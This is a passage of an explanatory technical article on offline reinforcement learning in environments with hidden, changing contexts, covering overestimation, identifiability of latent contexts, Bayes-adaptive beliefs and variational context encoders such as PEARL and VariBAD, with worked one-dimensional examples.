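# Adapting offline-trained agents to hidden changes in their environment: latent context inference and meta-learning

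## Offline training and hidden changes in the environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without interacting with the environment during training. This is useful when experiments are too expensive or could hurt someone. However, the agent may then be used in an environment that differs from the recorded one in ways its sensors don't detect, such as a headwind, a slippery floor or a new goal.

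One remedy is to infer the hidden quantity from recent experience and feed the estimate to the policy. Another, which overlaps with the first, is to train the agent on many variants of the environment until it learns a general procedure for adapting, without a separate model of what changed.

### Decision processes and recorded data

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, a horizon, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) assigns probabilities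 to actions in each state, and the aim is to maximize the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode. A policy that uses only the current state can be optimal because the state contains everything relevant, but this is no longer guaranteed when the state omits something relevant.

In the offline version, the learner receives a log of trajectories, each a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The policy that generated the log is called the behaviour policy. The learner usually does not know this policy, which may have been anything from novice to expert. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,000 trajectories per environment from agents at successive stages of training, so each log ranges from random to near-expert behaviour.

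Offline reinforcement learning can be confused with "off-policy" and "batch" reinforcement learning. Off-policy methods can learn from another policy's data but often also collect their own, and "batch" sometimes means gathering data in rounds. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) therefore reserves "offline" for learning with no further data collection, and the term has that meaning here. It describes only training; the trained policy then acts in the live environment, where its observations can affect its later actions.

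### Why unlogged actions look too good

Many offline methods learn a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Q-learning, the classic recipe, moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all next actions a′.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the maximum over actions in the update target. The maximum can select an action that was never taken in s′, where no data correct its estimated value. If that estimate is too high, the error enters the target, and the next round of updates carries it back to earlier states.

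Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each value estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten is +1 with probability 1,023/1,024. An overestimate becomes more likely as more actions are missing from the log.

An online agent that overestimates an action's value would try the action, receive a lower reward than expected and correct its estimate. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that an offline learner cannot correct itself this way, and that neural networks can worsen the error because their outputs vary smoothly, so raising the value of nearby logged actions may also raise the overestimate. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named the problem extrapolation error and observed that the estimate can be arbitrarily bad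 without enough data near the chosen action.

The standard remedy for overestimation is conservatism, which keeps the policy close to logged actions or lowers the estimated value of other actions. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count an action as logged in a given state if its share of the log in that state exceeds a small threshold, and they call the set of such actions the state's behavioural support. They argue that if a policy will keep adapting after training, pushing unlogged actions to near-zero probability discards behaviour that it may later need. They accept that overestimation returns once the constraint loosens and that a moderate amount of conservatism may still be necessary. Their argument matters for hidden changes because a change in the environment can make an action that was rare in the log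 the right one.

### The hidden context

The most common way to describe such changes is the contextual Markov decision process. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced it in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* for problems whose dynamics and rewards depend on a hidden static parameter, the context. In their example, the behaviour of a website's visitors depends on their age, location and device, which the site has to infer from that behaviour. Each context c in a set of contexts determines one transition function and one reward function, so fixing c gives an ordinary Markov decision process. The environment under one fixed c is called a task in this literature.

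Two years earlier, *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) had proposed a closely related model with stricter assumptions. For example, an agent swings bats of different lengths and weights, and a few hidden numbers fully determine how each bat moves. These numbers come from a prior distribution and stay fixed during a swing, and the agent knows when it has picked up a new bat. The reward is the same for every bat. The setup resembles that of later offline work: the agent first receives a large body of recorded data from several instances and then has to quickly perform well on a new one.

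Later authors loosened both definitions, which now differ mainly in emphasis. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows the context to be hidden or observed and to set the starting states as well.

Here the context is both hidden and unmodelled, meaning that it is neither part of the state nor labelled in the log. The engineers may well suspect that wind matters, but the learning algorithm receives no measurement of wind speed in training or in use. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) studies a log with the same gap, where the behaviour policy may also have seen the missing variable and acted on it. The paper's goal is to find the best single policy that ignores the context, whereas the methods covered here try to infer the context or at least react to it.

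### A one-dimensional example, and a cheetah

The smallest useful case has a state s that is one number, an action a that is one number, and the rule

s′ = s + a + c + ε,

with a cost of s′ squared at every step, so the agent wants to hold the state at zero. The context c is a constant push with mean 0 and variance 4. The noise ε has mean 0 and variance 1, independent of everything else.

A policy that cannot observe c treats it as its average, zero. It takes the action a = −s, which leaves s′ = c + ε, and the average cost per step is the variance of c plus the variance of the noise: 4 + 1 = 5. A policy that receives the true c as an input takes the action a = −s − c. Then s′ = ε, and the average cost is 1. Researchers call a policy with such privileged information an oracle. Not knowing the context therefore raises the average cost by 4, the variance of c.

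The lowest cost a policy can reach without observing c depends on how c changes over time. If c takes a fresh, independent value at every step, the past doesn't help and 5 is the minimum. If c keeps its value for a long episode, the state carries information about c, since a = −s moves it to c + ε. A rule that overshoots, a = −1.5s, uses this information without memory. The state then hovers around c/1.5, and the long-run cost is 4/2.25 + 1/0.75, about 3.1. If c instead jumps independently at every step, the same rule has a cost of 5/0.75, about 6.7, which is worse than the blind policy. When c stays fixed, a policy with memory can do better than the overshooting rule, because s′ − s − a equals c + ε at every step, and the policy can use a run of these readings to form a belief, a probability distribution over c.

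The standard laboratory version of the example is Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged running robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with a 17-number state and six motorised joints. In the *Ada-Diffuser* experiments (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a headwind pushes against the robot, and the state does not include the wind's strength. The joint torques correspond to a and the wind to c. The same torques in the same posture produce different motion with and without wind, so a policy that looks only at the posture cannot be right in both cases. There is no formula for the blind and oracle costs here, so researchers have to run both policies and compare them.

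Feng and colleagues varied how much the wind matters by setting it to 5 + m sin(nt) at time step t, and compared planning with the true wind against planning that ignored it. With m = 5 the wind clearly altered the transitions. With m = 0.2 it barely did, and conditioning on it brought little benefit. Similarly, in the toy example, when the variance of c is reduced from 4 to 0.04, the blind policy has a loss of 1.04, compared with the oracle's 1. A hidden variable can also alter the dynamics substantially without affecting which policy is best. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the mass and length of a pole balanced on a cart and noted that the best policy stayed the same, since a pole falling to the left always calls for a push to the left. A context method may therefore show little benefit because knowing the hidden variable would barely help in that test.

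### What changes, how fast, and how far

Contexts differ first in how often they change. The bat's length stays fixed for an episode. In one of the cheetah tests, the wind is constant within an episode and changes between episodes, following 10 + 5 sin(0.8i) for episode number i. In another, the wind changes at every step, following 5 + 5 sin(0.5t), and completes a cycle in under thirteen steps. An agent that averages over its last fifty steps would do well in the first cheetah test but learn almost nothing useful about the current wind in the second.

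*Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) also distinguishes a context that evolves by itself from one whose evolution depends on the state or the agent's actions. *Debiased Offline Representation Learning for Fast Online Adaptation in Non-stationary Dynamics* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot vacuum that rolls from tile to carpet. If friction is the context, this change is of the second kind, because friction depends on where the vacuum goes. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) extends the hidden-parameter model to allow this kind of change by adding a transition rule for the parameter.

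A hidden context may affect the dynamics or the reward, and this determines which observations carry information about it. The push c changes the next state. If the hidden quantity is instead a target g and the cost is (s′ − g)², g does not affect how the states move, and only the observed costs carry information about it. An agent that receives no reward signal during use then cannot infer g unless some other observation reveals it. Feng and colleagues also test hidden changes in reward, using a four-legged robot whose rewarded direction of travel reverses about every 100 steps. Whether the context affects the dynamics or the reward shapes the design of the context encoder, the network that turns recent transitions into a latent vector z summarising the context. Zhang and colleagues, who vary only dynamics such as gravity and joint damping, give their encoder states and actions. Nakhaei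 and colleagues, whose tasks may also differ in reward, add the rewards.

The distance between the test conditions and the training data matters as much. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates in-range test contexts, which fall within the limits of the training set and measure interpolation, from out-of-range contexts, which fall outside them and measure extrapolation. With several hidden variables, a test can be in range on one and out of range on another. Nakhaei and colleagues train on 20 tasks and test on 10 in-range and 10 out-of-range tasks.

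When the hidden context c lies outside the range in the log, it and the overestimation problem compound each other. Suppose c stayed between −2 and 2 in the log, and a competent controller compensated for it. The logged actions then lie roughly between −s − 2 and −s + 2. If c is now 5, the right action is −s − 5, which the log does not contain. Even with a perfect estimate of c, the policy would need an action whose estimated value is a guess, and a conservative method will steer it away from that action.

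Tests also differ in what the agent gets before its score starts to count. In a zero-shot test, it gathers evidence while acting, and every early mistake counts against its score. In a few-shot test, it first receives or collects some trajectories from the new task. Beck and colleagues include this difference in the training objective as the "shot" K, the number of free exploration episodes whose return is ignored, with K = 0 meaning none. Free exploration encourages the agent to take risks that would otherwise lower its score. It also assumes that the task stays the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore reject it for dynamics that change without notice, since the environment may have changed by the time the agent has the trajectories.

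Researchers use these labels differently. Ni and colleagues describe a line of work on "behaviour foundation models" in which transfer to new reward functions is called zero-shot because the model needs no further training. The model does need a few reward-labelled samples from outside before it can act, so such a test is few-shot by the definition above.

### What "meta-learning" covers

Meta-learning means learning to learn. Beck and colleagues describe meta-reinforcement learning as two nested loops. The inner loop takes the data gathered so far in one task and outputs an adapted policy. The outer loop runs across many tasks and adjusts the inner loop so that its policies earn more reward. The inner loop can take any form. It can be a general function of the whole history, which Beck and colleagues call a black-box method, or it can estimate which task the agent is in and act on the estimate,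 which they call task inference. Inferring a latent context is task inference, so most latent context methods are meta-learning methods in this broad sense.

Many authors count latent context inference as meta-learning. Nakhaei and colleagues put "meta reinforcement learning" in the title of a paper about a context encoder. Zhang and colleagues divide offline meta-reinforcement learning into gradient-based and context-based approaches, and place their own encoder in the second group. Feng and colleagues write that three rival methods learn their latents "via meta-learning". Their own method also infers a latent context and conditions on it, but they set it apart because it doesn't need data from multiple environments. Ni and colleagues distinguish meta-reinforcement learning, which starts from a task distribution specified before training, from Bayesian offline learning, where the learner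 has to build its own distribution over possible environments from logged data.

The narrower usage reserves the term "meta-learning" for methods without a separate context model. Gradient-based meta-learning finds initial weights that can adapt to a new task in a few gradient steps. In-context methods train a sequence model that uses its own history as input and adapts without changing its weights. A claim that latent context inference outperforms meta-learning, or the reverse, is hard to interpret without knowing which usage the paper follows.

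Two questions sort the methods better than the label does.

Dividing the data by task helps a great deal, because the learner then knows which transitions share a context. In the toy example, s′ − s − a has variance 5 over a shuffled set of transitions. If c and ε are both Gaussian, the learner cannot tell from this set whether the context has variance 4 and the noise variance 1, or the noise alone has variance 5. When the transitions are grouped by task, the variance within each group is 1 and, once the groups are large, the variance between the group means is about 4. A log without task labels but with its time order intact gives the learner some of this information, because neighbouring transitions tend to share a context or have related ones.

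Agents can adapt through a latent vector, a weight update, or a sequence model's history. The choice determines what the agent must compute while it acts and what can go wrong. An encoder can infer the wrong context, and a gradient step taken on little data can damage a working policy, which is Zhang and colleagues' objection to gradient-based methods in this setting. Ni and colleagues point out that these forms of adaptation can be combined, so some methods use more than one.

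| Method | Is the log divided by task? | What changes during use |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Konidaris | Yes, by instance | A belief over the hidden parameters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | A latent vector, updated at every step |
| Nakhaei and colleagues | Yes | A latent vector averaged over the context window |
| Feng and colleagues | No | A latent that evolves over time |
| Gradient-based meta-learning | Yes | The policy's weights |
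| In-context methods | Usually; each training history should come from one task | The history that the model reads |

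## When logged trajectories reveal the hidden context

A context encoder can extract only what the data contain. Even an agent that knows exactly how the environment works can be uncertain about the context, because a short window of noisy transitions can fit several context values. An offline learner must also learn how the context affects the environment from a log that doesn't record the context.

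### The belief in the one-dimensional example

Suppose that in the earlier rule s′ = s + a + c + ε, the push c is constant, c and ε are Gaussian with variances 4 and 1, and the agent knows the rule and both variances. Each transition then gives the agent one noisy reading of the push, y = s′ − s − a.

Before any reading, the agent's belief is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. Bayes' rule for Gaussian variables amounts to adding precisions, where precision means one divided by the variance. The prior contributes 1/4 and each reading contributes 1, so after n readings the belief has

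mean m = 4(y₁ + … + yₙ)/(4n + 1) and variance 4/(4n + 1).

The best next action, a = −s − m, cancels the current state and the estimated push. This leaves the error c − m plus fresh noise, so the expected cost after n transitions is 1 + 4/(4n + 1). It is 5 before any transitions, 1.8 after one and about 1.24 after four, compared with 1 for the oracle. The first transition removes 80% of the excess over the oracle's cost.

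After a single reading of 3, the agent's belief about the push centres on 2.4, because large pushes are rare and some of the reading is probably noise. If the push can drift, the agent must widen its belief between readings, so the variance of that belief levels off above zero.

### Adding the belief to the state

When the context is hidden, the agent needs its belief about the context as well as the current state, and the two together contain everything relevant. *VariBAD* (2019) calls this pair a hyper-state. In the push example it consists of s, m and the belief's variance. The next state follows the dynamics averaged over the current belief, Bayes' rule updates the belief after each transition, and the reward is averaged over the belief. The problem is then a Markov decision process again, called the Bayes-adaptive decision process. Its solution, the Bayes-optimal policy, earns the highest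 expected return possible for an agent that starts with only the prior over contexts.

The belief is a function of the history, so every policy on hyper-states is also a policy on histories (*Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation*, 2023).

In this process, the value of an action includes what the agent will learn from it. Every action in the push example is equally informative, but suppose instead that s′ = s + c·a + ε, where c is the strength of a motor. Each reading of c then has precision a², so an agent that stands still learns nothing about c. The Bayes-optimal agent may therefore use the motor harder at first than its current estimate alone would justify. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) presents a method for learning this kind of behaviour from logs and contrasts it with Thompson sampling, where the agent draws one possible task from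 its belief and acts as if it were the true one.

In the push example, the belief is just a mean and a variance. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that exact inference and planning with beliefs are generally intractable, so most methods learn an approximation. The Bayes-adaptive process assumes that the dynamics and reward stay constant within a task. Modeling a wind that changes at every step requires the more general version, in which the belief covers a hidden quantity that varies over time.

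### What the order of the data adds

The calculation above assumed that the agent knew the rule and both variances. An offline learner has to learn them from the log, which is possible only if they are identifiable, meaning no other rule or variances would produce the same distribution of data. If they are not identifiable, a larger log does not help.

The variance of the push can be separated from that of the noise if the readings are kept in time order, but not if they are shuffled. Suppose the push drifts with a constant variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.9 between successive values. Readings one step apart then have covariance 3.6, and readings two steps apart have covariance 3.24. Dividing 3.24 by 3.6 gives the correlation, 0.9, and dividing 3.6 by 0.9 gives the push variance, 4. The total variance of the readings is 5, so the noise variance is 1.

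Recovering the split takes three consecutive readings, which require four consecutive states. Two readings would give the learner only the variance and one covariance, too few to solve for three unknowns. If the push were drawn independently at every step, both covariances would be zero and the learner again could not recover the split.

### The four-measurement theorem

That calculation relied on knowing that the push and the noise add. Feng and colleagues prove a result that doesn't assume a formula for the dynamics. Let xₜ be the state and action measured at time t, and let cₜ be a context that may change at every step. Under three assumptions, the joint distribution of xₜ₋₂, xₜ₋₁, xₜ and xₜ₊₁ determines the belief over cₜ given those four measurements, up to an invertible transformation of cₜ. The learner needs neither task labels nor data from several environments.

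The theorem is about whether the belief is correct, and a correct belief can still be imprecise. In the push example with a constant c, four measurements give three readings of c, and the correct belief still has variance 4/13, or about 0.31. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the four-step distribution exactly, so the log must be large even though each window is short.

The argument goes back to econometrics, where *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables* (Hu and Shum, 2008) studied decision-makers who observe something the researcher does not. For example, a bus depot manager may know the road conditions when deciding whether to replace an engine.

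The proof is easiest to follow with a finite number of contexts. For fixed xₜ and xₜ₋₁, the table of probabilities with a row for each xₜ₊₁ and a column for each xₜ₋₂ is a product of three matrices, A·D·B. Each column of A is the distribution of xₜ₊₁ under one context, given xₜ. D is diagonal and holds the probability of the transition from xₜ₋₁ to xₜ under each context. B describes what xₜ₋₂ and xₜ₋₁ imply about the context.

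A depends on xₜ but not on xₜ₋₁, and B depends on xₜ₋₁ but not on xₜ. The learner can therefore build four tables, from two values of xₜ (x₁ and x₂) and two values of xₜ₋₁ (w₁ and w₂), and combine them so that B cancels. What remains is A·K·A⁻¹, where K is diagonal with entries

k(c) = p(x₁ | w₁, c) p(x₂ | w₂, c) / [p(x₂ | w₁, c) p(x₁ | w₂, c)].

The learner can compute this product from the log alone. The product's eigenvectors are the columns of A, so an eigendecomposition recovers how the next measurement behaves under each context. The learner can then use this to compute its belief about the context.

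The future observation xₜ₊₁ supplies the rows of the table. Without it, the learner has only the product of two unknown matrices, and infinitely many pairs give the same product. *Online Time Series Forecasting with Theoretical Guarantees* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem and explains why four observations are needed. Three would be enough if each observation depended only on the hidden variable, because three neighbouring observations would then be independent given the middle hidden value. In a control problem, each state also depends directly on the previous one, so the proof has to work with transitions. An agent choosing an action does not yet have the future observation, so the method of Feng and colleagues substitutes a generated one.

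### The three assumptions

Under the first-order Markov assumption, each step depends on the past only through the previous measurement and context. The proof also needs the previous context to influence the current measurement only through the current context or the previous measurement, a condition that Hu and Shum state separately. Feng and colleagues extend the result to effects that arrive up to n steps late, using windows of 4n + 1 measurements.

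The distributional variability assumption means that the tables can be inverted. Different beliefs about cₜ must lead to different predicted distributions of xₜ₊₁, and xₜ₋₂ must still carry information about xₜ once xₜ₋₁ is known. That information can come only through the context, so the context must persist to some degree.

The last assumption is that k(c) is positive and finite, and that for any two contexts, some choice of measurements gives different values of k. If no choice does, the two contexts have equal eigenvalues and the eigendecomposition cannot separate them. The quantity k is an odds ratio that measures how much starting from w₁ instead of w₂ favours arriving at x₁ over x₂. The context must therefore change how the next measurement depends on the previous one.

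Feng and colleagues describe the assumptions as "mild and natural" and argue that they simply formalise the context's influence on the dynamics. The push example shows that the condition on k requires more than such influence. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, log k = (x₁ − x₂)(w₁ − w₂), where w stands for s + a. This is the same for every c, even though knowing c reduces the cost from 5 to 1. If c is instead a friction coefficient, with s′ = c·s + a + ε, then for a fixed action log k = c(x₁ − x₂)(w₁ − w₂), where w is the previous state, and the condition holds. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, since the variance of the push in the drifting example could be recovered from the covariances without them.

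The same problem arises when the context affects only the reward. The context then changes the logged rewards, and the actions if the behaviour policy responded to it, but both depend on the current state and not on the previous measurement, so every factor containing c cancels from k. In Hu and Shum's bus example, their sufficient condition for distinct eigenvalues cannot hold when the hidden variable affects only the manager's costs, but it does hold when the variable affects how fast mileage accumulates. Rewards can still identify a reward-only context in another way, because each one depends directly on the context. *Consistency of the maximum likelihood estimator in seasonal hidden Markov models* (2018) cites a result of this kind, in which three consecutive observations identify a hidden Markov model with finitely many states if its transition matrix has full rank and the observation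 distributions are linearly independent.

### Why a relabelled context is good enough

Eigenvectors have no inherent order, so the proof doesn't establish which one corresponds to which value of c. Hu and Shum determine this with an additional assumption, for example that the median of the next observation increases with the hidden variable. Feng and colleagues make no such assumption and accept an estimate ĉ = h(c), where h is an unknown invertible function.

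In principle, a policy can control the system as well with an estimate ĉ = h(c) as with c itself, provided h is invertible. For example, if ĉ = −2c, the policy a = −s + ĉ/2 takes exactly the same actions as a = −s − c. A policy network can learn to undo h during training, although a complicated h makes this harder. An estimate of c² would be useless here because it does not show which way the push acts.

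### Logs divided by task

Many other methods rely on knowing which transitions come from the same task. Nakhaei and colleagues start their analysis from a model that receives the true task identity, then replace the identity with the encoder's output and assume that this output predicts rewards and transitions almost as well. If the remaining errors are at most ε_R for rewards and ε_P for transitions, the policy's value changes by at most ε_R/(1 − γ) + γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, a transition error of 0.01 already allows a change of 99, when the largest possible return is 100. The analysis assumes that the encoder can infer the task, which an identifiability theorem has to prove.

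*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) considers a log that contains only observations, grouped by demonstrator, with the actions hidden. If the demonstrators behave differently enough and share the same environment, the log determines the transitions and each demonstrator's policy up to a reordering of the action labels. Grouping by task helps less when each task's log comes from a different behaviour policy, because the learner may mistake the policy for the task.

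A log can also lack context labels but consist of whole trajectories, each recorded under one fixed context. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) presents a method for clustering such trajectories. Its guarantee requires trajectory length to grow in proportion to the number of states. On a mixture of two gridworlds, the method labelled 96.6% of trajectories correctly, compared with 73.2% for the standard expectation-maximisation algorithm from a random start.

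Clustering requires that trajectories from different contexts rarely look alike, a condition that *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) formalises as separation. In the push example, if c is either 1 or −1, guessing it from the sign of the average of four readings is wrong about 2.3% of the time. The theorem of Feng and colleagues does not require the context to be identified this reliably, but it depends on the order of the data and on the more technical conditions on k.

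### Tests on the cheetah

Feng and colleagues checked the theorem on the simulated cheetah with a wind that changes at every step. They trained encoders on blocks of different lengths, fitted a linear probe (a least-squares map from the latent vector to the true wind), and tested it on held-out blocks. The estimates were poor with blocks of four or fewer measurements, better with blocks of 5 to 20, and worse again with longer blocks. Returns rose with the accuracy of the estimates.

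Blocks of four measurements performed poorly, even though four is the theoretical minimum. The paper attributes this to optimisation being more stable with longer blocks. The belief calculation suggests another reason, that a correct belief from three transitions can still be wide. The paper attributes the poorer results for blocks longer than 20 to redundant input and harder optimisation.

The results also supported the theorem's requirement for a future observation. The probe's mean squared error was 0.12 with the true next observations, 0.18 with generated ones, and 0.28 without the step that uses generated observations to refine the estimate. A linear probe is a strict test because the theorem allows any invertible h, including nonlinear ones.

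Further tests used hidden target speeds that affect the reward after a delay or over several steps. As blocks grew from 6 to 20 measurements, the variance explained by the probe rose from 0.72 to 0.86 for delayed effects and from 0.75 to 0.88 for cumulative ones. The encoder can therefore recover reward contexts in practice, although the condition on k does not cover contexts that affect only the reward.

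The researchers tested the assumptions separately. They fitted a probabilistic model of the dynamics that takes the true wind as an input, then measured how far its predicted next states differed between pairs of wind values. They repeated the comparison for k using 600 logged transitions. Both differences were clear under the strong wind (m = 5) and almost vanished under the weak one (m = 0.2). Across settings, ignoring the wind reduced reward more when the wind values were easier to tell apart.

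For this family of winds, a context that barely affects the transitions cannot be identified, and knowing it would not help. A hidden goal matters even though it does not change the transitions.

The tests can also pass when the assumptions fail. Suppose the context sets the probability of slipping to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the log records only whether the robot slipped. The variability assumption fails because an agent that is certain of 0.5 makes the same prediction as one that considers 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely. Pairwise comparisons cannot detect this, since any two contexts predict different slip probabilities. Practitioners also cannot run these tests on an ordinary log, because the tests need the true context.

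### Near-deterministic dynamics and narrow logs

The theorem uses probability densities, which Li and colleagues explicitly require to be bounded and continuous. If the dynamics are deterministic, the density of the next state is an infinitely narrow spike, and k is no longer a finite positive number. MuJoCo, which simulates the cheetah, computes the next state deterministically from the current state, the torques and the external forces. The smooth densities in the tests above came from the fitted model.

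This is more a gap in the proof than evidence that inference fails. In the push example without noise, an agent that knows the rule can determine c exactly from a single transition. Hu and Shum observe that most empirical models in economics include random shocks that keep the densities above zero. Sensor noise on a real robot would also smooth the distribution of measurements, but the logged state would then be only an estimate, and the Markov assumption may fail.

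Narrow logs are a more serious problem. Suppose an expert who can feel the push recorded the log and always played a = −s − c. Every logged transition then satisfies s′ = ε. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) proves that when the expert acts on a hidden context, separate transitions do not identify how the dynamics depend on it, only an average shaped by the expert's choices. In this example the averaged model predicts a next state near zero for every state and action, so an agent planning with it would treat all actions as having the same effect.

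Whole trajectories reveal the context, because s + a equals −c at every step. However, the log contains only one action for each state and context, so no analysis of it can show what another action would have done. A deterministic expert also violates the condition on k, because it gives all other actions probability zero. If the behaviour policy had added some random variation to its actions, the log would show the effects of other actions under the same push.

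The guarantee also covers only contexts that occur in the log. If the logged pushes lie between −2 and 2, the data determine the relabelling h only on that interval, and the encoder may map a push of 5 to any latent value.

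## Training the latent context with a variational objective

Even when a log determines the context c in principle, the learner has to infer it without labels. Methods therefore usually learn a latent vector z that makes the recorded transitions easier to predict. Variational training turns this idea into a loss based on the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network maps data to a distribution over z and a decoder network predicts the data from a sample of z.

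### Deriving the bound

Write τ for a logged trajectory s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁ and so on. The prior p(z) is the distribution of z before any data. The encoder q(z | τ) outputs a distribution over z, usually a Gaussian, which serves as the belief. The decoder p(τ | z) gives the probability of the trajectory's states and rewards for a given latent. It takes the actions as given, because they come from the behaviour policy and not from the environment. Apart from the starting state, it is a product over time steps of

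p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, z) · p(rᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, z).

The learner would like to maximise the log evidence, the log-probability of the data averaged over all latents:

log p(τ) = log ∫ p(τ | z) p(z) dz.

With neural networks this integral has no formula. The derivation in *VariBAD* gets around it by multiplying and dividing by q(z | τ), which turns the integral into an average over the encoder's output:

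log p(τ) = log E_q[p(τ | z) p(z) / q(z | τ)].

The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality):

log p(τ) ≥ E_q[log p(τ | z) + log p(z) − log q(z | τ)].

The last two terms make up a KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q − log p], which measures how far q departs from p and is zero only when they are equal. The result is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

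log p(τ) ≥ E_q[log p(τ | z)] − KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z)).

The first part is the reconstruction term, which is high when latents drawn from the encoder predict the recorded states and rewards well. The KL term penalizes every departure of the encoder's output from the prior, and therefore penalizes encoding information about the trajectory. The gap between the two sides of the bound is KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z | τ)), the divergence of the encoder's output from the exact belief. With the decoder held constant, raising the ELBO therefore moves the encoder's output closer to the exact belief.

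To train both networks by gradient ascent, the learner samples z as μ + σ·η, where μ and σ are the encoder's mean and standard deviation and η is standard normal noise. This reparameterisation trick lets gradients pass through the sampled z into the encoder. All trajectories share one encoder, so inferring the context at deployment takes a single pass through that network.

### One residual, worked through

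Take the push example again, and suppose the log holds a single transition with residual y = s′ − s − a = 2. Let z be the push itself, with prior N(0, 4), and let the decoder predict y with N(z, 1). If the encoder outputs N(m, v), then

reconstruction = −½ ln 2π − ½[(2 − m)² + v],

KL = ½[v/4 + m²/4 − 1 + ln(4/v)].

| Encoder output | Reconstruction | KL | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact belief, N(1.6, 0.8) | −1.399 | 0.725 | −2.124 |
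| Prior, N(0, 4) | −4.919 | 0 | −4.919 |
| Overconfident, N(2, 0.01) | −0.924 | 2.997 | −3.921 |

The log evidence can be computed directly here, because y has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 5. It is −2.124, which equals the bound for the exact belief. An encoder that ignores the data and returns the prior has zero KL but predicts badly. The overconfident encoder predicts best of the three, but its bound is still below that of the exact belief, because the KL term penalizes it for being more precise than one noisy reading justifies.

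Many implementations multiply the KL term by a weight β. With β = 0.1, the best encoder output for this residual is N(1.95, 0.098), which is the exact belief after ten readings of 2. The latent still gives roughly the right push, but its variance no longer measures how uncertain the agent should be. A large β instead keeps the output near the prior.

### PEARL: training the encoder through the critic

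In *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) replaced the term for reconstructing states and rewards with the loss of a critic, the network that estimates Q(s, a, z). Their method, PEARL, is not offline because it collects new data during training, but its encoder is a useful reference point for offline methods.

The encoder takes a set of transitions (s, a, s′, r) from one task, maps each one separately to a Gaussian over z, and multiplies the Gaussians together. Multiplying Gaussians adds their precisions, as in the exact belief update in the push example, except that PEARL's product leaves out the prior, which contributes a precision of 1/4 in that example. The order of the transitions doesn't affect the result. Rakelly and colleagues justify this by noting that a set of transitions is enough to identify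 the task when the state is fully observed. When they used a recurrent network instead, which does depend on the order, performance was comparable but optimisation was slower.

The loss is the squared difference between Q(s, a, z) and its update target, plus β times the KL divergence from the encoder's output to a standard normal prior. This is a bound on a likelihood only if one treats the critic's squared error as a negative log-likelihood. Rakelly and colleagues also describe the KL term as an information bottleneck that keeps z from storing more about the training tasks than the agent needs.

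In the PEARL experiments, training the encoder through the critic worked better than training it to reconstruct states and rewards or to maximise the policy's return. A version of PEARL that used a point estimate of the latent z instead of a distribution failed in a navigation task that gave a reward only near a hidden goal. PEARL explores by Thompson sampling, drawing one z per episode, so without any spread in z it could not try varied guesses.

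A latent trained this way can miss anything that doesn't change the value estimates. Two floors with different friction but the same Q-values may get the same z, which is harmless until the reward changes. In offline training, the critic overestimates the value of unlogged actions, and these errors also affect the encoder through its gradient. The encoder ignores order, so it produces one blended estimate for a window in which the wind changed halfway.

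PEARL's results also suggest a possible problem for offline training, where the agent has only old data. Rakelly and colleagues drew the encoder's context only from recently collected data, which they refreshed every 1,000 training steps. Performance dropped significantly when they used data from the whole history of past policies instead.

### VariBAD: decoding the past and the future

VariBAD keeps the reconstruction term and extends it over time. A recurrent network reads the states, actions and rewards up to time t and outputs the mean and variance of a small latent, with five dimensions in the paper's experiments. From that latent, the decoder predicts the transitions and rewards of the whole trajectory, including those after t. The loss is a sum over time steps, where each step's term is

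ELBOₜ = E_q[log p(τ | z)] − KL(q(z | τ up to t) ‖ q(z | τ up to t − 1)).

The prior at each step is the previous step's belief, so the KL term penalizes the encoder only for changing its belief. The first prior is a standard normal distribution.

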